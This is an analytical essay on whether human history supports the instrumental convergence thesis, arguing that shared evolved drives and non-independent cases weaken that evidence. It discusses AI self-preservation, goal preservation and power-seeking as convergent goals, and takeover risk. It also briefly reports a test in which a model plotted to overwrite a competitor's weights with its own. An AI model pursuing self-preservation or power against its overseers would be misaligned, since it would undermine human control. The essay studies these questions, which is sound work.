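# Why human history is a weak test of what AI systems with arbitrary goals would pursue

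## The convergence thesis and the appeal to human history

Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals would still pursue many of the same means. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use it to predict something about a machine whose goals they don't know. If almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running and gather resources, the system could come into conflict with people even if nobody built it to be hostile. The case for the idea rests mostly on abstract reasoning about goals and means, but human history also seems to support it. Societies that disagreed about God, property and the proper way to live have wanted much the same tools and weapons, which suggests that an agent with a quite inhuman goal would want them too. Critics reply that those societies had a good deal in common despite their different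 beliefs.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. AISafety.info's introductory article *What is instrumental convergence* illustrates the difference with a donor who gives to an organisation that helps the poor. Better lives for the poor are her final goal and the donation is instrumental, since she would stop giving if she found out that the money did no good. Filling a cup with water helps with thirst and little else, but other instrumental goals, such as earning money, help with nearly everything. People can also want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means. Someone who runs from a burning house wants to live and also has things to do next week, and an observer cannot tell from the running alone how much each reason contributed.

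### Bostrom's two theses

The standard statement of the convergence thesis is Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses, one about goals and one about means.

The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so that a mind of nearly any intelligence could in principle have nearly any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A machine could excel at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis, though Bostrom thinks the thesis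 can stand without it. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will actually build. The argument from history relies on the thesis for the notion of an *arbitrary goal*, which is a final goal taken from the whole range of possible goals, with no presumption that it resembles a human one.

Bostrom's second thesis, the *convergence thesis*, offers a way to predict a machine's behavior even if its final goal could be anything. He claims that agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue the same instrumental goals, because reaching those would raise their chances of success in many different situations. Behavior might also be predicted from what the designers put into a system, or from the fact that it copies a human mind, but the convergence thesis relies only on which means are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom expects the prediction to improve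 with intelligence, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goal. In the formal statement, he writes that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue these instrumental goals, but just before it he writes "almost any intelligent agent". The difference matters a lot when predicting what one unfamiliar machine will do.

He names five such means:

- *Self-preservation*. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being there, even if it places no value on its own existence.
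- *Goal-content integrity*, which means keeping its present final goals. An agent that wants something else tomorrow will not work tomorrow for what it wants today.
- *Cognitive enhancement*, or better reasoning and more information, because these improve decisions.
- *Technological perfection*, or better ways of making and doing things.
- *Resource acquisition*. Space, time, matter and energy can serve almost any project once the technology is good enough.

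Each of these tendencies holds only under certain conditions. Bostrom illustrates this for cognitive enhancement with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives" in earlier papers, but Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. People in modern societies have excellent instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. The argument from history depends on distinguishing instrumental reasons from urges.

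### Technological perfection

At its simplest, Bostrom writes, seeking better technology means seeking more efficient ways to turn given inputs into outputs that the agent values. A software agent might want faster algorithms so that it can think faster on the same hardware. An agent that has to build things might want engineering that produces a wider range of structures, more reliably, from cheaper materials and with less energy. The agent has to weigh these gains against the effort and resources required, including those needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it and integrate it with what it already has.

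Whether a technology is an improvement also depends on whose goals it serves. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddites, the English handloom weavers who opposed them, expected the looms to make their skill worthless, and Bostrom grants that they may have had good instrumental reasons for resisting. He concludes that "technological perfection" must be understood in a special sense, with a technology's costs and benefits judged within a particular social setting and by the final goals of a specified agent. This weakens the thesis, because "agents with many different goals want better technology" then comes close to "agents want whatever technology is better for their goals", which is nearly true by definition. The thesis still has content because it also claims that particular technologies are better for a great many goals at once.

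Bostrom makes that further claim most firmly about a *singleton*, a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and can set global policy alone. It would have instrumental reason to perfect the technologies that let it shape the world to its designs, probably including self-replicating spacecraft and highly capable molecular manufacturing. In a footnote, he lists reasons it might still hold back. It may foresee no use for a capability, or decide that the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. Its final goal may rule out some line of research. It may worry about its own stability, as a world government might decline to develop weapons that would do terrible damage if the government later fell apart. Or it may have made a binding commitment that has since become inconvenient.

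Bostrom ends the footnote by noting that some present reasons for developing technology, such as an unwanted arms race, would not apply to a singleton, which has no rivals. An agent with rivals may have to build a weapon it would rather do without, because the others are building it. Nearly all human societies have had neighbours and none has ruled the world, so human history is a record of agents with rivals. For superintelligences that may face powerful competitors, Bostrom says that strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands. He therefore finds the singleton the clearest case, and history contains no example of one.

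### The argument from history

Bostrom does not rest his thesis on the human past. His argument for each of the five means is that it would help, whoever the agent was, and where he turns to people it is mainly to explain the qualifications. Other writers do offer people as evidence. AISafety.info, for instance, finds some degree of convergence among humans, who want many different things but often end up trying to make money or go to college. Extended to whole societies and to technology, the reasoning goes like this:

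1. Human societies have differed greatly in their values, that is, in their final goals.
2. These societies nonetheless sought the same technologies.
3. So the value of technology as a means does not depend on the final goals of whoever seeks it.
4. So agents with arbitrary goals, including AI systems with such goals, would seek it as well.

The Strategy Bridge's *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* dates the worldwide competition between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1947 to 1991. The two countries professed opposite views about property, religion and the state, but both built nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites.

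Historians can check the first two lines, with allowances for people like the Luddites. The problems are in the later steps. Line 3 follows only if nothing else that the societies had in common would explain their agreement. A *shared cause* is a factor present in all the cases that could produce the agreement between them by itself. If ten wedding guests with opposed politics fall ill on the same night, and all ten ate the oysters, a doctor can learn very little from their political differences. Rivalry is one possible shared cause here, since a state with an armed neighbour has reason to arm under almost any creed. Human nature is another, and it applies more widely.

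An *evolved drive* is a motive, such as fear of death or desire for status, that natural selection has made common in a species. Americans and Soviets disagreed about property, but both feared death and cared about their standing, and people like that will want strong weapons whatever their official doctrine. On this objection, line 1 is true only within a narrow band. Bostrom himself writes, in a passage against treating machines as if they were people, that human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher, and Benny Hill, a television comedian, are close neighbours. He would expect even an alien to care about food, injury and offspring if it had evolved, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these. If evolved drives were enough to produce the agreement between societies, that agreement would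 have appeared whether or not the convergence thesis holds for agents that lack them. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, would then be close to one, so the agreement would give little reason to change one's mind about the thesis.

The convergence thesis could still be true despite this objection, and human history is still relevant to some questions. It contains many examples of instrumental reasoning that ends in technology. People who feared death, for example, used physics and their beliefs about what their neighbours were doing to decide to build missiles and work out how. But history contains no examples of instrumental reasoning that starts from goals far from human wants.

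### Three claims that history might test

The convergence thesis contains claims that need different evidence, and asking whether history supports the thesis as a whole can obscure this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that Bostrom's definition infers one claim from another, as the word "implying" shows. The first, the *usefulness claim*, is that certain means would help to achieve most final goals. The second, the *pursuit claim*, is that most intelligent agents would pursue those means. Thorstad calls these Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. He adds a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that a wide range of agents would pursue such means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that AI threatens human existence by seeking power needs this last claim, and he thinks its defenders have not established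 it.

Testing the usefulness claim would require checking whether societies that acquired a technology got more of what they finally wanted than similar societies that did not. That many societies sought the technology is only indirect evidence, because people also pursue things that do them no good. The comparison would also have to cover a wide range of final goals, or it would show only that technology helps with safety, comfort and prestige. But the claim hardly needs support from history. For example, a person can see that cheaper energy would help a sand-counter by thinking about what counting sand involves.

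History is more direct evidence about the pursuit claim, since historical records show what agents actually pursued. But a fair test would need agents whose final goals really varied widely, and some account of what else they cared about. Thorstad separates pursuit from usefulness mainly because agents have several goals at a time. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He also mentions, but sets aside, a further difficulty. The step from usefulness to pursuit usually assumes an agent that is well described as having goals and optimising for them, and artificial systems may not fit that description.

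Evidence for catastrophic pursuit would have to show how much power people seek. Thorstad observes that most people want some money, far fewer would seize great power to the serious detriment of others, and very few want control over all of humanity. He denies that this is only because they expect to fail, and says that most normal people find the prospect of world domination rather unappealing. That seems right about most people, but history could not settle whether it is true of the exceptional ones who set out to conquer everything within reach, because armies, distance or death stopped them. To tell unwillingness from inability, we would need a case in which somebody could have taken complete control at little risk and had no rival to fear, and no such case exists.

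In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses formal decision theory to examine the claim that power is a convergent goal and finds an element of truth in it. He warns that the claim may predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. He finds that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, the claim is most informative about the kind of agent for which humans provide the least evidence.

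### Human examples on both sides

People who find convergence plausible and people who doubt it both cite human cases. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) drew on interviews with six AI researchers, none of them sceptical of the risk. She judged the conceptual argument for power-seeking to be strong and the empirical evidence from AI systems, as of 2023, to be weak. In a footnote on the conceptual argument, she quotes an interviewee who calls instrumental convergence a very clear argument and adds that "we can observe some of these effects in human systems and corporations".

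The interviewee was Victoria Krakovna, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind who was giving her personal views. In the summary published as AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, her view of AI risk rests roughly 60 per cent on conceptual arguments and 40 per cent on empirical examples. She gives more weight to theoretical arguments that come with examples, and counts instrumental convergence among them. Yet she also called the evidence for power-seeking quite uncertain and thought that the AI systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to display it, so the examples came from human institutions instead. She mentioned institutions only in passing, and a whole argument should not rest on that remark. Corporations are a slightly better case than nations in one respect, since a company has a charter and no fear of death. But people with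 the usual drives run it, and a company that fails to bring in money closes, so both shared causes remain.

Thorstad's bank example counts against the convergence thesis, and unlike the argument from history, it escapes the objection from shared drives. Thorstad wants to show that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, and one genuine case is enough for that, however unrepresentative the agent may be. A generalisation about agents with arbitrary goals needs supporting cases that are reasonably typical of such agents. The bank example also gives no estimate of how often machines would hold back, because Thorstad is held back by human scruples.

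The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne described four ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI and raised difficulties for each. One was alignment, in which the systems do not destroy humanity because doing so would not promote their goals. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) replied that they had failed to raise a significant challenge to that one. Svarc points out that nation-states have long-term goals too. They set up sovereign wealth funds, keep armies when no war threatens, and favour some people over others, so one can expect them to come into serious conflict with somebody. That alone is little reason to think they will destroy humanity. One would want a concrete mechanism, such as nuclear weapons together with the psychology of whoever controls them.

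Svarc's objection to the convergence thesis in particular uses the example of a father, who wants some power and resources because he could not look after his children without any. It does not follow that more power is always in his interest. Svarc argues that the thesis does not specify how much power an agent will seek or how it will trade power against other things. Showing that AI systems threaten humanity would require the far stronger premise that, for a wide range of plausible goals, a system has the best chance of getting what it wants, all things considered, by pursuing power even if this destroys humanity.

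Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede much of this. They themselves apply the example of states to power-seeking, and agree that a state that seeks power need not obliterate its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. But they think AI may not face the restraints that states do. Peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable strength, and humanity may be unable to deter machines vastly stronger than itself. They add that they are considering a period of thousands of years, over which states too carry a serious risk of an extinction-level catastrophe.

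The point about deterrence is a good one, but it also weakens history as evidence for convergence. It discounts the restraint of states because that restraint developed under conditions that AI may not share, and the appetite of states for weapons developed under the same conditions. Perhaps the restraint can be discounted more heavily than the appetite, but that would take an argument about which conditions produced which behaviour. Svarc's example of the father has a similar problem. It works as a counterexample to the idea that more power is always better, but the father is no better a guide to machines than the superpowers are, because his modest ambitions come from a human life with children in it.

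Cappelen and colleagues defend the convergence argument with an assumption about how AI systems may be treated, rather than with human history. Developers might constantly destroy systems and replace them with better models, take the product of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. Under such treatment, they argue, a desire for power or survival would be more likely to end in catastrophe. Their argument only requires this consideration to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. They cite tests on AI models as evidence that alignment can fail. In one test, a model plotted to overwrite a competitor's weights, the numbers that define a model, with its own.

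## Identifying the drives that human societies share

Evolved drives can explain why societies with opposed creeds wanted the same tools only if people in all those societies had the drives and the drives could have led them to the tools independently of their creeds. The obvious candidates are survival, security and status. Survival means avoiding hunger, injury, disease and death. Security is protection from other people, which even someone healthy and well fed may worry about. Status, as psychologists use the word, is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person gets from others.

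### Why human minds should be alike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, argued in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that human brains are nearly identical because humans reproduce sexually. He starts from complex adaptations, traits such as eyes or wings that need many genes working together. Suppose gene B is useful only in a body that already has gene A. While A is rare, B seldom helps its carriers, so natural selection does little to spread it. B can spread only after A becomes common, and then a third gene that depends on both may spread too.

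Sexual reproduction makes it hard for a complex adaptation to exist in only a few members of a species, because each child gets a new mixture of its parents' genes. If an adaptation needed six genes, and each occurred independently in one person in ten, only one person in a million would have all six, and most of that person's children would not inherit the full set. So by the time an adaptation is complex, nearly every member of the species has it. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of the machinery behind human emotions, except for differences between men and women where selection has pushed the sexes in opposite directions.

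Readers of LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, criticized its biology. Gene B can spread while only a fifth of the population has gene A, because selection for it, though only about a fifth as strong, may still be enough. Some species also have two different kinds of male. In certain wasps, winged males look much like females, while wingless males have heavy jaws and fight to the death. Yudkowsky's reasoning still holds if every male carries the genes for both forms and develops into one of them, but then a shared set of genes need not produce a single kind of mind.

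When the forum reran the essay, one reader called it "more wrong than right". Another wrote that human minds would still fill a very small part of the space of possible minds even if the boldest claims about differences between sexes, races and cultures were all correct. The second reader seems right, and that is nearly enough to support the objection to the argument from history. The differences between people only have to be small compared with the differences between people and a machine that counts sand, so the objection can hold even if people aren't near-copies of each other.

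Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect that nearly all people share whatever complex drives humans have. He does not show which drives those are, or how strong they are in any particular person, so a reader could accept every step of his argument and still doubt that the desire for status is one of them.

### The human cluster

Bostrom pictures human minds as a tight cluster, and Yudkowsky's essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* similarly fits all of humanity into "a tiny little dot" on a map of possible minds. Yudkowsky adds that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. These are only illustrations, since nobody knows how to count possible minds or measure the distance between two of them, and the dot might look bigger on a map drawn to another scale. But it is hard to dispute that computing digits of pi is a possible final goal and that no known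 society has lived for anything like it.

Yudkowsky warns against claims about *all* possible minds. There are 2 to the power of a trillion ways to fill a trillion bits, so a claim that all minds up to that size do something has an enormous number of chances to be false. Bostrom's convergence thesis avoids this problem because it is only about what is likely, but no sample of actual minds could cover so large a space.

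In Bostrom's comparison, an evolved extraterrestrial might well care about food, injury, offspring, temperature, predators, disease and saving energy. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and perhaps care about its reputation. So all three of the drives at issue could evolve on another planet. If archaeologists found missiles in the ruins of all ten of ten extinct alien civilisations, the peculiarities of primates could not explain it. That would make it better evidence for convergence than human history is, although natural selection could still explain the missiles.

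Other evolved species would probably be less likely to share some human motives. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces kindness to a shortcut in primate brains. Our ancestors had to guess what other apes were thinking, and the easiest method was to use their own brains as a model, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on his toe. An alien species that tracked alliances by explicit calculation might never have developed kindness this way. If this is right, self-regarding motives are the most likely to be common among evolved creatures, and they also lead most directly to weapons.

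### Is status a basic motive?

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) make the fullest case for a universal desire for status, reviewing studies from psychology, sociology, anthropology, economics and public health. By their criteria, a fundamental motive must affect people's long-term well-being and health, prompt many kinds of goal-directed behavior, not derive from another motive, and appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. They judged that the desire for status meets all four criteria.

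They report studies of friends, colleagues and neighbours in which people with more status were happier, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45, where zero would mean no linear relation. When business students graduated and joined new groups, those who gained status became happier and those who lost it became less happy. The broadest evidence comes from the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener, who surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. In every region, people who felt more respected tended to have higher well-being, even after Tay and Diener controlled for whether people felt socially accepted.

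Older research found that in the United States, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia alike, employees with a higher rank in their organisation were more satisfied. People evidently preferred higher rank under both capitalism and communism, the rival economic systems of the Cold War. Rank also brings pay and authority, however, so respect may account for only part of the satisfaction.

Anderson and colleagues admit that cross-cultural research on status is scant. More seriously for this report, they tested only one rival explanation for the desire for status, namely that people want it in order to belong. They did not rule out that people want it for the food, help and protection that respected people receive, and they say that today's social conditions could produce a widespread desire for status even if evolution played no part. The reply about ideologies covers whether people learn to want status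 as a means. The review also finds no equally universal desire for power. Some people want power and others actively avoid it, so a shared wish to be admired does not by itself explain why states try to dominate each other.

### The surveys across countries

A more direct way to look for shared drives is to ask people around the world the same questions. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 15,915 people, collected first between 2016 and 2019 and again during the pandemic in 2020. Participants rated up to 66 statements, such as "I think about how to protect myself from dangerous people", on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements cover seven motives: self-protection, avoiding disease, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate, and caring for relatives.

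In the first wave, country averages for self-protection ranged from 3.59 in Germany to 5.52 in Uganda, and for status from 3.76 in Spain to 5.81 in Senegal. People in every country reported both motives to some degree, but the amount varied considerably. Average status scores fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Spain, Chile and Peru. Roughly 15 per cent of the variation in status scores was between countries and the rest was between people in the same country, as estimated from the published averages and standard deviations with each country counted equally. The United States and Russia had similar averages for self-protection, at 4.46 and 4.52, but only 84 Russians took part, a quarter of a century after the Soviet Union ended.

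These country averages are less reliable than they look. Pick and colleagues recruited whoever was convenient, including students and paid online workers, and the average age in the first wave was 24. Between the two waves, the American average for status dropped from 4.37 to 3.70, which moved the United States from near the middle of the list to the bottom. Americans can hardly have changed that much in a few years, so the pandemic or the choice of participants probably accounts for much of the drop. People may also understate how much they want status. *Be careful what you wish for*, a set of five preregistered studies with 1,811 participants, found that people give less status to anyone who seems to want it, which gives people a reason to hide the desire.

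Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked at values instead of motives, and asked how much of the variation lies between countries and how much within them. They used three sets of data, each with its own questionnaire:

| Questionnaire | Who answered | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19 (European) | 42,359 |
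| World Value Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and concluded that culture does not determine values in any strong sense. They also ruled out that the result was an artefact of people judging themselves only against their compatriots, or of nationalities using rating scales differently.

Fischer and Schwartz's study seems to count against the claim that human societies have had very different final goals. In that study, the values rated most important and agreed on most widely concerned autonomy, relatedness (close ties to others) and competence. Schwartz's list of ten value types, in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), has separate entries for power, which includes social status, and for security, but Fischer and Schwartz single out neither as universal. Their study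 therefore supports a general likeness between peoples better than it supports these particular drives.

Differences between countries can also be small either because people everywhere want much the same things or because people in every country disagree a great deal along the same lines. *Burnout among psychotherapists*, a later study of therapists in 12 European countries, reads Fischer and Schwartz in the second way, since agreement within countries was low too, and reports a similar pattern in its own data. Which reading is right matters less to the argument from history than one might expect, because if every country has some ambitious people and some frightened ones, every country has people who will want missiles.

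Measurement error makes countries look more alike than they are. Suppose the real variation in some value is 100 units, with 10 between countries and 90 within them. Careless answers and vague questions might add another 100 units, nearly all within countries. The share between countries would then fall from 10 per cent to about 5, even though people's values had not changed.

Even so, other studies suggest the same. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* asked people for examples of what a value means in practice, and most of the examples varied more within countries than between them. In *Personality traits across countries*, a person's country explained on average 1.8 per cent of the variation in personality. Personality is not the same as values, and therapists are an unusual sample, so these studies extend the finding more than they strictly replicate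 it.

None of these surveys can show that anybody wants something for its own sake. Someone who agrees that "it's important to me that others respect my rank or position" may enjoy the respect, or may need it to keep a job. The answers also change over time. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed 10,860people over 11 years and found that about half the variation in value scores was within the same person from one year to another. If people's final goals are fairly steady, the questionnaires must also measure much else. The participants in all these studies also live in a world of shared trade, schooling and films, so their similarities may be partly recent.

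### From drive to technology

A drive that everyone has leads people to make or buy a tool only if they also believe the tool would help them get what they want. If the want comes from human nature and the belief comes from looking at the world, a society's official creed isn't needed to explain why its people adopted the tool.

Farming is the clearest example of the drive to survive. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a summary of Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, says that the number of modern humans grew from about a quarter of a million to 60 million between 60,000 and 3,000 years ago, and attributes the increase to the higher yields of agriculture. People in the Middle East, China and Mexico took up farming independently, and they did not need to share a religion to want enough food. However, the population growth does not prove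 that they took up farming because they feared starvation. According to the same summary, early farmers often ate less healthily than hunter-gatherers, with too little vitamin D for instance, so farming fed more people but did not necessarily feed each of them better.

The atomic bomb is the obvious example for security. Refugee physicists urged the United States to look into building one because they feared that Germany would build one first. After the United States used its bombs on Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union hurried to finish its own. Both decisions follow from a wish not to be at another country's mercy and a belief about what a rival had or might soon have, rather than from a theory of property. The belief matters as much as the wish, so the evolved drive led both countries to the same choice only in combination with rivalry.

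People who want status seek technology wherever others admire those who own it. The Tsimane' are an indigenous Amazonian people who traditionally live by hunting and gathering but now also earn money. Anderson and colleagues report that Tsimane' men who earn more spend a larger share of their income on conspicuous items such as watches and radios. This fits a desire to impress, but richer people in most places spend a larger share on things they could do without, and people also enjoy listening to the radio. In *Striving for superiority*, an experiment with 226 participants, people felt better when they alone had high status. If people want more than their neighbours have, each radio in the village gives someone else a reason to get a better one, and they can never all be satisfied.

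These cases are at most slight evidence for the convergence thesis. Three different wants led to technology, but all three belong to one species, and they led to crops, bombs and radios, which have little in common except that we call them all technology.

### Doubts about a common human nature

Several kinds of critic think this account overstates how alike people are. In 2010 the behavioral scientists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists generalise about humanity from participants who mostly come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that such people are often unusual. The surveys above partly address this problem, since they include Senegal, Uganda and Pakistan. But a student who fills in a questionnaire in Kampala may still have more in common with a student in Toronto than with a herder a day's drive away. Strack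 and Dobewall quote an earlier finding that Schwartz's model of values "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". The surveys barely cover societies without schools, wages or states, which would be the most informative for this question.

Sotala summarises a book by Cochran and Harpending that gives a biological reason to doubt that all human societies share the same drives. They concede that people have had too little time in the past 50,000 years to develop new complex adaptations, but they think that smaller changes have spread quickly and given different populations slightly different minds. They point to dogs, whose breeds differ greatly in temperament although most are only a few centuries old, and to a Russian scientist who bred friendly foxes in forty years. For people, the best-supported examples are physical, such as the ability of adults to digest milk. Apparently no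 one in central and northern Europe could do this 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, and about 80 per cent can now. The psychological claims are far more speculative, because the functions of most of the recently spread genes are still unclear, and Sotala does not test them.

Even if they were right, a drive would only be stronger in some populations and weaker in others. It would disappear altogether only where it had become useless, as sight did for fish living in dark caves, and fear of death was probably useful everywhere our ancestors lived.

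The strongest objection to the shared cause is that ambition may come from culture or the economic system. People in a market economy can turn money into respect, and they see advertisements every day for ways to do it. In the small bands in which our ancestors lived, according to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, status depended less on possessions and more on competence and generosity. *Be careful what you wish for* notes anthropologists' reports that the Navajo and the Zuni kept people out of authority if they seemed to want it too much. Anderson and colleagues accept this kind of variation, but they hold that people everywhere want respect, whether they earn it by hunting well or by having good ideas in a design firm.

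This reply preserves the claim that the drive is universal, but it weakens the explanation. If what people admire depends on their culture, a universal desire for admiration cannot by itself explain why so many cultures ended up with the same machines. Something else must have made those machines admirable, perhaps their usefulness. So if the critics are right about status, the agreement between societies is somewhat more surprising and supports convergence a little more. The added support is small because societies copy each other. A village that learns from traders both to want radios and to admire people who own them is not an independent case.

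### How strong the case is for each drive

Survival is the clearest example of a shared drive. Natural selection could hardly have produced a lasting species whose members did not mind dying, and Bostrom thinks that survival is usually among people's final goals, so we don't really need to survey cultures to identify it. The drive readily explains why societies wanted food, shelter and medicine, whatever their beliefs. It explains long-range missiles less well, since a person who only wanted to survive might prefer to live far from any country that had them.

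The drive for security ranks close behind. Pick and colleagues found some concern with self-protection in all 42 countries, and most evolved creatures with dangerous neighbours would have reason to share it. Security is also the best explanation for the military technology that makes the Cold War such a striking example. Rivalry contributed too, but this hardly matters for judging the argument from history, because both fear and rivalry were present in Washington and Moscow.

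Researchers have studied status more thoroughly than the other two drives, and they have good evidence that people in very different countries care about it. But it is the weakest of the three explanations for why societies agreed on technology, because people who want respect can pursue radios, hunting or the priesthood, depending on what their neighbours admire. Status is probably a better explanation of why people keep improving a technology that their society already values than of why so many societies came to value the same ones.

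## Calculating how far history should change a belief

Evolved drives make agreement between societies weaker evidence for the convergence thesis. How much weaker depends on a few quantities that people who cite history rarely state. Nobody knows their exact values, but even rough guesses show which ones matter, and that adding more societies strengthens the evidence much less than one might expect.

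### The likelihood ratio

A wet street in the morning suggests that it rained overnight, but how strongly depends on how often something else wets the street. Suppose rain always wets it, and a cleaning lorry wets it after one dry night in ten. A wet street is then ten times as probable after rain as after a dry night, so the likelihood ratio is 10. If the lorry comes after nine dry nights in ten, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1. The wet street is then very weak evidence of rain, even though rain always wets the street.

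By Bayes' theorem, the new odds that a belief is true are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio. A belief of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, so a ratio of 10 raises it to 10 to 1, or 91 per cent, while a ratio of 1.1 raises it only to 52 per cent. The result also depends on the starting belief. Someone who had given rain a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would reach only 53 per cent with the ratio of 10.

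How strongly the agreement between societies supports the convergence thesis depends on how probable that agreement is if the thesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the thesis is false. People who make the argument from history usually explain how well the thesis predicts the agreement, which addresses only the first probability. The dispute is about the second, because evolved drives could produce the same agreement even if the thesis were false.

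### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that good evidence requires more than a high likelihood ratio. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and would very probably have agreed with it less well if it were false. A severe test is one that the hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. *Statistical science and philosophy of science: where should they meet?* (2014) gives a weaker version, meant as a minimum that all sides could accept, in which agreement is not evidence for a hypothesis if a false hypothesis would probably have agreed with the data too.

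Mayo has two complaints about relying on likelihood ratios alone, and both apply to history. The first is that a ratio compares a hypothesis with a particular rival, which may be a poor one. In an example she takes from three authors she is criticising, a single white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90 per cent of swans are white" against "all swans are black", because the second theory rules out white swans. But seeing that swan does very little to show that the true figure is 90 per cent rather than 30.

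Critics of the convergence thesis believe that frightened people with armed neighbours want weapons whatever their ideology, and the Cold War is consistent with that. The Cold War does refute the theory that a society's ideology alone decides which tools it wants, which is the equivalent here of the black-swan theory, but hardly any critic holds that theory.

Her other complaint is that researchers who try many comparisons and report only the one that worked can find support for nearly anything. The United States and the Soviet Union are a favourite example partly because their arsenals were so alike. Someone looking for two hostile societies with similar weapons could probably have found a pair in most centuries whether or not the thesis is true, so finding one barely tests it. It would be better to list the societies before looking at their technology.

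Many Bayesians reply that once the data are in, only the likelihoods matter, not how severely anyone tested the hypothesis. This dispute makes little difference to the objection from shared drives. If the agreement would have been very probable even if the thesis were false, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the thesis has passed an easy test, so both sides should treat the agreement as weak evidence.

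### Counting independent cases

Twenty societies with opposed creeds and the same tools are twenty pieces of evidence only if each society came to want the tools separately. They may not have, because societies descend from common ancestors and copy their neighbours. Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who was in the audience when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of cultures in 1888. According to *Parasites and politics*, Galton held that societies that took a trait from the same source are duplicate copies of one original.

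*Neighbours and relatives* notes that countries with more IKEA stores tend to have more Nobel prizes, because both are concentrated in northern Europe. If each Scandinavian country is counted as separate evidence, the data seem to confirm a causal link that isn't there. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* says that cross-national research normally treats each nation as a separate data point, and mentions a search that found over 13,000 publications with "cross-national" in the title or abstract. The United States and the Soviet Union were not independent cases either, since the American bomb spurred on the Soviet one and both countries started their missile programmes with German rockets and engineers.

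Statisticians have a formula for how much this costs. Suppose there are n cases and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that each merely repeats the others. The effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the error in an average. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance, a measure of random error, by n. If the errors are correlated, they partly reinforce one another, so the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is n divided by that factor.

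Twenty societies with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20 divided by 10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones. Two hundred count as 1.99, and adding more can never raise the count above 1/ρ, which is two in this case. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty societies count as about seven and the limit is ten.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed the same effect in sources of information generally. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* applies their analysis to people who ask for advice, and suggests that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, since each new one adds so little. Nobody has measured ρ for the desire for technology, so 0.5 is only an example. But a historian who treats twenty societies as twenty cases is assuming that ρ is zero, which is surely wrong.

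### The Seshat databank

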